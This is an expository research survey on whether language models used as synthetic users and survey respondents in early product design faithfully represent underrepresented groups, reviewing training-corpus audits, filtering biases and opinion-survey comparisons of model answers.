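# Do language models trained on web text represent underrepresented groups' values faithfully when designers consult them?

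## How language models came to speak for users in early design

In early design, a team decides whom a product is for and what it has to do, before anyone builds it. The team identifies the stakeholders, who are the product's users and anyone else it will affect. It then works out what they need and value, and writes some of this down as requirements. Designers have usually learned about stakeholders by interviewing them, surveying them or watching them work. In the 2020s, a growing number of teams began to put the same questions to large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. A model can answer as a patient, a tenant or a benefits claimant within seconds, without the team having to find a real one.

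### What early design decides

Suppose a town is designing an online application for disability benefits. The team lists claimants, caseworkers and the finance office as stakeholders and bases its requirements on what they want, but nobody thinks of claimants who cannot speak on the phone. The town then signs a contract for a system that confirms each claim by phone. Adding another way to confirm claims later would mean changing the contract, the software and the caseworkers' training. The omission is also hard to notice, because the team will probably recruit its usability testers from the same list.

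Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s, is a method for catching such omissions. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", especially in moral matters. They ask designers to look for both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. They also ask designers to give a reason for including each group and, just as importantly, for leaving a group out.

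The method combines three kinds of investigation. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, illustrates them with web cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. A conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and considers how to trade those values off. For cookies, the researchers drew on the literature on research ethics to define five criteria for informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A technical investigation examines how the technology supports or hinders those values. In 1999, two leading browsers still accepted every cookie by default without telling the user, as they had in 1995. An empirical investigation studies how stakeholders understand and rank values, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. When the researchers evaluated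 their redesigned browser, they had to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them.

Designers can do conceptual work at their desks. In *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, Chen and Zhu (2019) analyzed a tool that displays students' online discussions as a network. They inspected the tool and relied on their own knowledge of university classes. They split the direct stakeholders into instructors, students who use the tool and students who refuse it. The indirect stakeholders included academic advisers and future classes whose discussions an instructor might compare with the present one. The list is thoughtful but depends on what the two researchers knew.

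Critics have questioned this dependence. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, report the criticism that the method's recommended values lean Western, liberal and civic. They compare the method with participatory design, which grew out of a 1970s movement to give workers a say over workplace technology and which includes users as full participants. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, argue that the definition of a stakeholder determines who is considered and therefore what counts as a problem. The usual definition covers anyone a system affects, so it would include even the owners of for-profit prisons in the design process. In practice, designers choose the "key" stakeholders by their own judgment, which makes a tool that offers to supplement that judgment appealing.

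### From personas to synthetic users

Before language models arrived, designers already used personas, which are fictional individuals who each stand for a group of users. A persona usually takes up a page or two and includes a name, an age, an occupation, goals and frustrations. A good one helps a team keep somebody other than themselves in mind. *Synthetic users*, a 2025 review of the practice by Gu, Chandrasegaran and Lloyd, notes that a persona cost $49,000 on average in 2010 and that many rest on no first-hand data. Personas based on designers' intuition tend to be more stereotypical than those based on user data, even when the team has made inclusiveness a goal. Designers added language models to this practice, which already had known faults, at four points.

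Some systems use a language model to list stakeholders. *The Empty Chair* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a transcript of a discussion about a university's sustainability policies and prompts it to write detailed biographies of three people whose perspectives are missing. The prompt suggests considering other university affiliates, residents of the Boston area, and people with no interest in sustainability, so the prompt writer does much of the imagining. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) automates the search. A model lists stakeholders, then answers as each of them in turn and names others, and the program merges duplicates. Since the same model makes every suggestion, a group it omits in the first round may well remain missing.

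*An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) compares ChatGPT's stakeholder lists with a reference list for a NASA mission. ChatGPT correctly identified about seven stakeholders per attempt, but only two, the NASA administration and mission operations, appeared every time. It always left out environmental factors and external systems, although the prompt had asked for them. The institutions around a space mission are well documented, so this is a fairly easy test for a model, and it does not cover marginalized people. Still, the variation between attempts is a reason not to rely on a single list.

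Models also write personas. Gu and colleagues chose a persona created by human experts for their experiment because the reliability of model-written ones was uncertain. Even personas that draw on surveys or census data are typically static documents, as *PersonaCite* (2026) points out, and designers cannot ask them questions.

In a simulated interview, a language model known as a synthetic user answers as if it were a research participant. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial services that need only a short description to begin, such as a low-income immigrant parent in Oakland who does not speak English. The service then produces interview transcripts and research notes that resemble those of an empirical study, although no such parent has taken part. Any information they contain about these parents must come from the model's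 training text or from data the team has supplied.

Finally, models fill in surveys. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), Argyle and colleagues reported that a model could reproduce the distribution of survey answers across demographic groups, and called its simulated respondents "silicon samples". The earliest simulators were designed to simulate populations, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), and later ones to simulate individuals. Park and colleagues used self-reports from about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews, to build digital twins, which are synthetic users that each draw on one real person's record. The twins reproduced participants' answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

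Design teams adopt these tools mostly for practical reasons. Salminen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 64% of design research teams were short of time, 46% were short of money and 31% had trouble recruiting participants. A simulated interview also requires no consent form or ethics review. The people a team knows least about are often the hardest to recruit, so a substitute is most tempting for them. Salminen and colleagues advise against synthetic users for marginalized populations in particular. In May 2026, 79% of the 150 researchers who answered User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* were concerned about amplifying bias across underrepresented groups, and nearly 63% said their teams had no guidance on synthetic users. User Interviews sells access to human participants and found its respondents largely through its own channels, so they may be more skeptical than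 other researchers.

### How a model comes to answer as someone

A language model is trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights hold the regularities of the text, including how people of many kinds write about themselves and how others write about them. Training does not check whether a sentence about disabled people was written by a disabled person.

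A model at this stage is awkward to consult because it continues any text and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In a common version, people write example answers and compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This adds the preferences of the raters, and of the company that instructs them, to whatever the web text contained. Post-training also shapes the default answer, the one a model gives when the prompt names no group or person. Salminen and colleagues suspect that company guardrails help explain why synthetic users are so often progressive and positive, but their article is conceptual and does not test this explanation.

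A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes this kind of prompting as the dominant way of making synthetic users. In the invented town, a designer might type: "You are a 46-year-old disabled woman applying for benefits. How do you feel about this form?" The prompt does not change the model's weights, but it becomes part of the text the model continues and so affects which continuations are likely. It contains only three facts about the woman, and the model fills in everything else from what its training associated with such descriptions, which can include stereotypes.

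Some systems put more into the prompt. Gu and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and gave it a full persona named Natalie. Their program picked up to three keywords from each question, searched the conversation for earlier exchanges with the same keywords, and pasted those into the next prompt so that Natalie would not contradict herself. This consistency makes a character more believable but adds no information about the people she represents.

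How much the model can draw on depends partly on whether a group is underrepresented, which can mean three things. Its members may be scarce in the training text, as claimants who seldom write online would be, so the model has had little to learn from. They may be scarce in research samples because recruiters do not reach them, so few real answers exist to check the model against. Or they may be scarce among the people who make design decisions. A group can be underrepresented in one sense but not another. For example, disabled bloggers could be plentiful in the training text while the town's design team has no disabled member. The model may then have a good deal of text to draw on, but nobody on the team is well placed to notice its mistakes.

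### What "faithful" can mean

A model's answers can resemble a group's in one way but not in others, and resemblance does not give the group a say. Suppose that 120 disabled claimants in the invented town rate the statement "The town should get my medical records directly from my doctor" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Forty-eight answer 1, twenty-four answer 3 and forty-eight answer 5, so the average is 3. A model that answers 3 every time matches the average, but it would leave the designers thinking that claimants are indifferent, when four in five of them feel strongly. This is flattening within a group, which makes the members look more alike than they are. To match the group's spread, the model's repeated answers would have to be 1, 3 and 5 in the same proportions as the claimants' answers. The designers might then see that the form should offer a choice.

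Matching one person is harder. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. A claimant who answers 1 when the average is 3 has a deviation of −2, which a faithful digital twin must reproduce. If the twins' answers were shuffled among the 120 claimants, the average and spread would stay the same, but the predictions would belong to the wrong people. Few studies have tested for this. Of 52 empirical papers that applied such predictions, Ahn and colleagues found that 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across multiple questions. None of the six reported whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for everybody.

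A model can also get the differences between groups wrong, which da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, show with three imaginary models that all reproduce the overall distribution of answers perfectly. The same thing can happen with averages in the invented town, if the 120 claimants consist of three groups of forty:

| Claimants (invented figures) | Real average | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
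|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mental health condition | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Blind | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| With limited mobility | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| All 120 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Model 1's answers differ too little between groups. Model 2's differ too much, which makes the type of disability look like a stronger predictor of opinion than it is. Model 3's differences are the right size but assigned to the wrong groups, so a team that trusted it would offer extra privacy safeguards to blind claimants and overlook the people who most wanted them. The subgroup error, the gap between a model's answers for a group and the group's real answers, is 1.5 points for both.

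da Silva and colleagues put numbers on these failures. They measure the distance between every pair of groups, take the median, and divide the model's median by the human one. A ratio of 1 means that the groups differ as much as they should. With gaps between averages standing in for their distance between whole distributions, the ratio is 0 for Model 1, 2 for Model 2 and 1 for Model 3. They then check, with a rank correlation, whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in both sets of answers. Model 2 scores a perfect 1 on this and Model 3 scores −0.5, which exposes the error that the ratio missed. All of these calculations need a human reference sample, that is, real answers from members of each group.

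Much of early design relies on conversation rather than ratings, and a model is faithful there if its words sound like group members' own accounts. Sounding human is much easier. According to Gu and colleagues, Hämäläinen and colleagues found that people took GPT-3's answers to an open-ended questionnaire for human more readily than real human answers in over half of cases. A designer who has never met a claimant can judge little beyond whether an answer sounds human. In the invented town, a claimant who answers 1 might explain that an old psychiatric admission is in her medical file and that her neighbor works in the benefits office. A model answering as her might also choose 1, but explain that everyone deserves control over their personal data. The ratings agree, but only from her explanation would the team learn to restrict which caseworkers can open a file.

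## Audits of the training text: whose writing is in it

The claimant who feared a neighbor reading her medical file can influence a model's answers only if she, or somebody with a similar story, wrote about that fear somewhere a developer later collected text. Most people's worries never enter the training text. Some people have no internet access, and many others read without writing. Web crawlers miss part of what people do write, and developers discard most of what the crawlers collect. Researchers have measured these losses by auditing training corpora, the collections of text that models learn from. For these audits, an underrepresented group is one whose members wrote little of the training text.

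### Who gets online and who writes

About 2 billion people do not use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In high-income countries 93% of people use it, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Use is also lower in rural areas than in cities (63% against 82%) and slightly lower among women than men (74% against 79%). A model therefore learns about people who are offline mostly from what other people write.

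Even among people who are online, some groups write more of the training text than others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the sources that developers trust most. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men and city dwellers, and a small number of them write most of the content. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In a public replica of GPT-2's training data, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and large British and American news outlets supplied the most. Racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

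Language further limits whose writing is available. W3Techs (2026), which surveys web technology, found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which reported 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on that crawl, lists 122 language codes that each cover less than 0.1% of the pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, or roughly 270,000 pages. Amharic, with about 35 million, has fewer than 100,000. The 1.7 billion figure is a preliminary estimate because the report found sources for only seven of the speaker counts, but the page shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics.

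### What filters remove

A raw crawl contains spam, pornography, computer code and many copies of privacy policies, so developers filter it before training. The best-studied case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Filtering cut the English text in that snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. One filter removed every document containing any word on a blocklist, such as "sex" or "porn". The list's compilers originally wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

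In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped the blocklist. Web pages rarely identify their writers' backgrounds, so the researchers estimated each document's dialect with an existing program built from 60 million tweets and US census data. One of the dialects was African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

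The list was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of documents containing the words "lesbian" and "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% and 36% of them respectively. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list removed this ordinary writing about lesbian and gay people along with a lot of pornography.

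English speakers outside the richest countries are scarce in C4 too. For every 10,000 of its pages hosted in the United States, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Some writers in these countries will have published on American servers, so the figures probably exaggerate the gap.

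Other filters give each document a quality score. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, and a document scored higher the more it resembled the first kind. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect is modest. Scores are one percentage point higher in areas where homes cost twice as much, where the share of adults with degrees is 17 points higher, or where the share of urban residents is 14 points higher.

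Disadvantages tend to occur together, though. By these estimates, a school newspaper would score about 7 points lower in an area that is 42 points more rural, where the share of graduates is 34 points lower and homes are worth a quarter as much. Together, all the characteristics the researchers measured explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

The filter's scores also varied with subject and style. Among student opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. This is worrying for designers because people usually describe their own needs in the first person. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as high as those from reliable ones, so the scores did not indicate accuracy either.

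*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a much wider sample than school newspapers. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries from it, and scored another page from each site. A filter like GPT-3's, set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, removed 33% of those by home inspectors. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed about 20% of the pages by dental assistants and by people who called themselves "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some of the Asian pages mixed languages.

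Lucy and colleagues found that most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, and that a country's wealth had no clear relationship with its pages' scores. Both results complicate the view that filters serve the powerful. A page's subject often mattered more than its author's identity or location, so filters probably remove the most writing from a group when its members write about things that Wikipedia and the news seldom cover. The study did not examine race or gender, which people state less often on such pages.

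Developers still use filters of these kinds. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent open model, describes length rules, which removed 40% of the documents in the pool, and a check for English. Length rules apply regardless of who is writing, but they remove the largest share of text from people who write mainly in short posts and comments. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes using two toxicity classifiers on web text.

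Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 recent filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove web pages in African American English than pages in the mainstream variety. Filters can also disadvantage some writing within a smaller language. The quality filter in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores Somali pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, which lowers the scores of news articles full of Somali names. The corpus also has no text in Maay Maay, another variety from Somalia.

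### Text about a group and text by it

The amount of text in a dialect is a poor guide to how much its speakers have written. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics, to read about a thousand C4 documents that a classifier had labeled as that dialect. Even among the documents the classifier was most confident about, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

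The readers judged that 51% of the texts with such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made. Others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." At least 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier had picked out shared passages with hip hop lyrics. Native speakers may well have written those lyrics, but they are performances and a poor record of how anyone talks to a benefits office. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure is much less reliable.

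It is harder to tell whether a text about a group was written by its members or by outsiders when both use the same dialect. Much of the web's text about disability benefits, for example, could come from newspapers, charities, law firms and government offices. If so, a model trained on it would learn how caseworkers describe claimants, and perhaps little of how claimants describe themselves.

The way a group is portrayed can vary considerably with who is writing. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in the paragraphs about Jewish people and 65.7% in those about Arab people, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, and there was none in its articles from Al Jazeera, a news organization based in Qatar. Researchers can learn whether a model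 repeats outsiders' portrayals of a group only by comparing its output with the group's own accounts.

### Whether size makes up for a small share

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever larger language models, that a larger crawl does not guarantee diversity. They reasoned that the same kinds of people are overrepresented at every step from internet access to filtering, and a larger crawl repeats those steps. Gururangan and colleagues cite them for the related point that collecting and filtering whatever text is available on the web makes training data more homogeneous.

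Deas and colleagues counted documents in African American English in 12 open corpora, and four of their results allow a rough test of the argument:

| Corpus | Documents | Share in African American English | Number in African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% | 281,000 |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% | 3.1 million |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% | about 13 million, projected from a sample |
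| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% | 16,000 |

FineWeb has more than a hundred times as many documents as C4, but the share in African American English is less than half as large. The share is about thirty times smaller still in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and its developers built the classifier from another language model's ratings. The classifier's decisions may depend partly on format rather than content, since Common Crawl describes a 2026 paper in which rewriting documents in Wikipedia's style changed the decision on about 7% of them.

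The last column of the table supports the opposite case, that a small share of a vast corpus is still a lot of text. The numbers remain large even after allowing for the classifier's mistakes. In C4, the native speakers confirmed roughly two in five of the documents they checked and attributed about half of those to native speakers. At the same rates, Dolma would still have around 600,000 genuine documents, far more than any design team could gather through interviews. For a large group with a strong online presence, there may well be enough examples for a model to learn from.

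Eight language codes, including those for Cherokee and Kashmiri, each round to 0.0000% of the August 2026 crawl, which means about a thousand pages each at most. Designers also tend to ask about groups much narrower than the speakers of a language. The web may have 270,000 pages in Gujarati and still have almost nothing by blind Gujarati speakers who have applied for benefits.

A group's share of the training text matters separately from the number of documents. Because a model produces likely continuations, the most common voices in its training text should have the most influence on its default answers. A persona prompt can give rarer text more influence, but it helps only if members of the group wrote enough of that text and the prompt's description elicits their writing more readily than other people's writing about them.

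### From training text to answers

These audits counted dialects, occupations, places and mentions of identity. They did not measure values, and what they counted is at best loosely related to what people care about. A Black American who writes in mainstream English adds nothing to the count of African American English, and two claimants with opposite views on sharing medical records may write the same way. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a group's presence in a corpus does not ensure that the resulting voice technology serves its members well.

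The audits also cover corpora that anyone can download, but design teams mostly consult commercial models. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text of GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the developers had not released it. They included open corpora that imitate commercial ones. These are probably the best substitute, but a company may filter its text differently or buy material that web crawlers can't reach.

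Even when the corpus is public, its effect on a model is hard to isolate. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a model built on one that Google trained on C4, 294,000 questions. Each question named people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. UnifiedQA gave Jewish people the flattering role more often than Arab people, which fits the wording of the corpus. The researchers did not train a second model on altered text to see whether the bias would shrink, and they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

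A model's training text can also contain more variety than appears in its answers. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) questioned four chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard, about how they represent the world. They found that diverse ways of understanding it were present in the training data but stayed relatively hidden in the output. They also asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. The tree looked much the same when they added that the user was from Iran. The chatbots are old, and the study was exploratory, with no measured error rate. Still, the results suggest that adding more of a group's writing may not be enough to correct how a model represents that group, especially as post-training can narrow the range of answers afterward.

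## Opinion surveys put to models with no group named

A design team sees a model's answers, not its training text. Researchers test whose views those answers resemble by asking models opinion survey questions and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. In the studies below, the prompt names no group, or none narrower than "an average human being" or a US voter, so the studies measure the model's default answers.

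### How OpinionQA scores a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 US polls that the Pew Research Center conducted between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and family life. Pew also records details about respondents, such as age, income and religion, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 demographic groups answered every question.

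They gave the questions, with lettered answer options, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token. They excluded the option to refuse, ignored all other tokens, and scaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The resulting percentages can be compared with a group's survey answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes a second common method, in which the model writes out the percentages itself.

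To compare the two sets of percentages, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. If a whole group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" therefore comes closer than one that answers "not at all". The largest possible distance is the number of options less one, so the score for a question is:

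score = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose that 10% of a group choose option 1 on a four-point scale, 20% choose option 2, 30% option 3 and 40% option 4, while a model gives the same options 40, 30, 20 and 10%. To match the group, 30% of the model's answers must move from option 1 to option 2, because the model has 40% on option 1 and the group has 10%. Then 40% must move from option 2 to option 3, because the model has 70% on the first two options and the group has 30%. By the same reasoning, 30% must move from option 3 to option 4. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the model scores 1 − 1.0 ÷ 3, or 0.67, even though it leans the opposite way from the group.

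A model's overall score for a group is the average over all the questions.

### Which Americans the answers resemble

All nine models matched the US public less closely than the least typical of the 60 groups did. Most models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other. The scores for individual groups differ much less. The table compares davinci, a base model (one without post-training), with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI post-trained on human feedback.

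| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Black | 0.796 | 0.701 |
| White | 0.784 | 0.698 |

Santurkar and colleagues say that all the models poorly represent people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The differences are small. For davinci, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups is 0.025, equivalent to moving 7.5% of the answers by one option on a four-point scale. For text-davinci-003, the gap nearly disappears, and people aged 50 to 64 have a slightly lower score (0.696) than those over 65.

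Black Americans score slightly higher than white Americans in both columns, although African American English is very scarce in web corpora, so a group's share of the training text does not fully explain its score. Scores differed more by religion in text-davinci-002, another post-trained model, which scored 0.729 for Muslims and 0.728 for Hindus but 0.770 for agnostics.

OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people, whereas the base models had come closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes. The post-trained models' answers were also far more one-sided. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Democrats disagree among themselves much more than that, which helps explain why the model's scores are low even for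 liberals.

Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published account of this kind of training were over 65. They add that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models, so the link between the raters and the models' lean is a guess. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to its base models, so post-training need not have this effect. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives.

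The revised version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which includes models from 2026, compared 41 models with 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, using a left–right score based on 46 policy questions. Every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o and GLM 5 Turbo were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative models, was to the left of the average woman. The prompt asked models to pretend to be a US voter, but most answers stayed the same without that instruction.

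Aldahoul and colleagues also tested three model families before and after post-training, which is a cleaner comparison than Santurkar and colleagues could make between OpenAI's models. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B were near the political center, and Llama 3.1 70B was moderately to its left. Post-training moved Falcon 2.9 points to the left, Qwen 3.4 and Llama 1.0, which put all three around −2.75, compared with an average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. At least across these three families, most of the lean users would encounter came from post-training rather than from web text.

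### Comparisons between countries

Pew's panel covers only the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. The latter covers people's moral, religious and political beliefs in many countries. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. Their similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much two sets of percentages overlap and does not account for the order of the answer options.

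The model's default answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from opinion there. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian did not help, since the answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

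In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later updated), Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. One runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers asked each model to answer as "an average human being", tried ten variants of that phrase on all but the oldest model, and plotted the average beside 107 countries and territories.

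On the map, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. Its average distance from a country was 2.42, compared with 2.39 for GPT-3, so four years of development had not brought the default answers closer to those of countries overall. The models all leaned toward self-expression but varied between secular and traditional values, with no trend over time.

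*Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion using psychological measures. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), it found that models' responses were outliers among the world's populations and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

Studies of newer models mostly find the same lean. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map test on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be plotted, and the other ten fell in the self-expression half of the map. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers given as a "typical person" fell in the map's Catholic European zone, which is still Western but not quite where Tao and colleagues had found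 OpenAI's models.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compared the answers with those of respondents in 13 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' default answers in English and the human answers was between 0.31 and 0.37.

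Some of this gap is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer, while people in a population give different ones. Even the best single answer in the example above, option 3, would leave a gap of 0.27. Asking in the local language changed the average gap by no more than 0.034, and it made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models.

### The objection that the scores measure the test

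All these comparisons assume that a model's choice depends on what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3 in the revised version. They asked the models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on facts such as sex, health insurance and income, and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million respondents.

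Every model was biased toward the option labeled A. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men. To cancel such effects, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave every option nearly the same probability on every question, even on whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

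Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to uniformly random answers than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the population's, but they were closer to the census responses than to random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options can seem to represent some groups better than others, even though its answers contain no opinion. If it gave each of four options 25%, it would score 0.83 on OpinionQA's formula against a group that answered 10, 20, 30 and 40%, but only 0.62 against a group that answered 5, 5, 10 and 80%.

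When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reran the Pew questions, models appeared to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. People over 65 have the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people have the least even of any marital status. Their low scores may therefore reflect how much they agree among themselves more than how the models behave. Santurkar and colleagues had found broadly the same ranking of groups after shuffling the options, but that check can't settle the matter, because evenly spread answers stay evenly spread after shuffling.

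Models' cultural scores can also depend on how the survey questions are formatted. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects what a question means, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries they compared.

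Khan and colleagues also revisited a report that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model ranked countries when it had to favor one side. When the researchers added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

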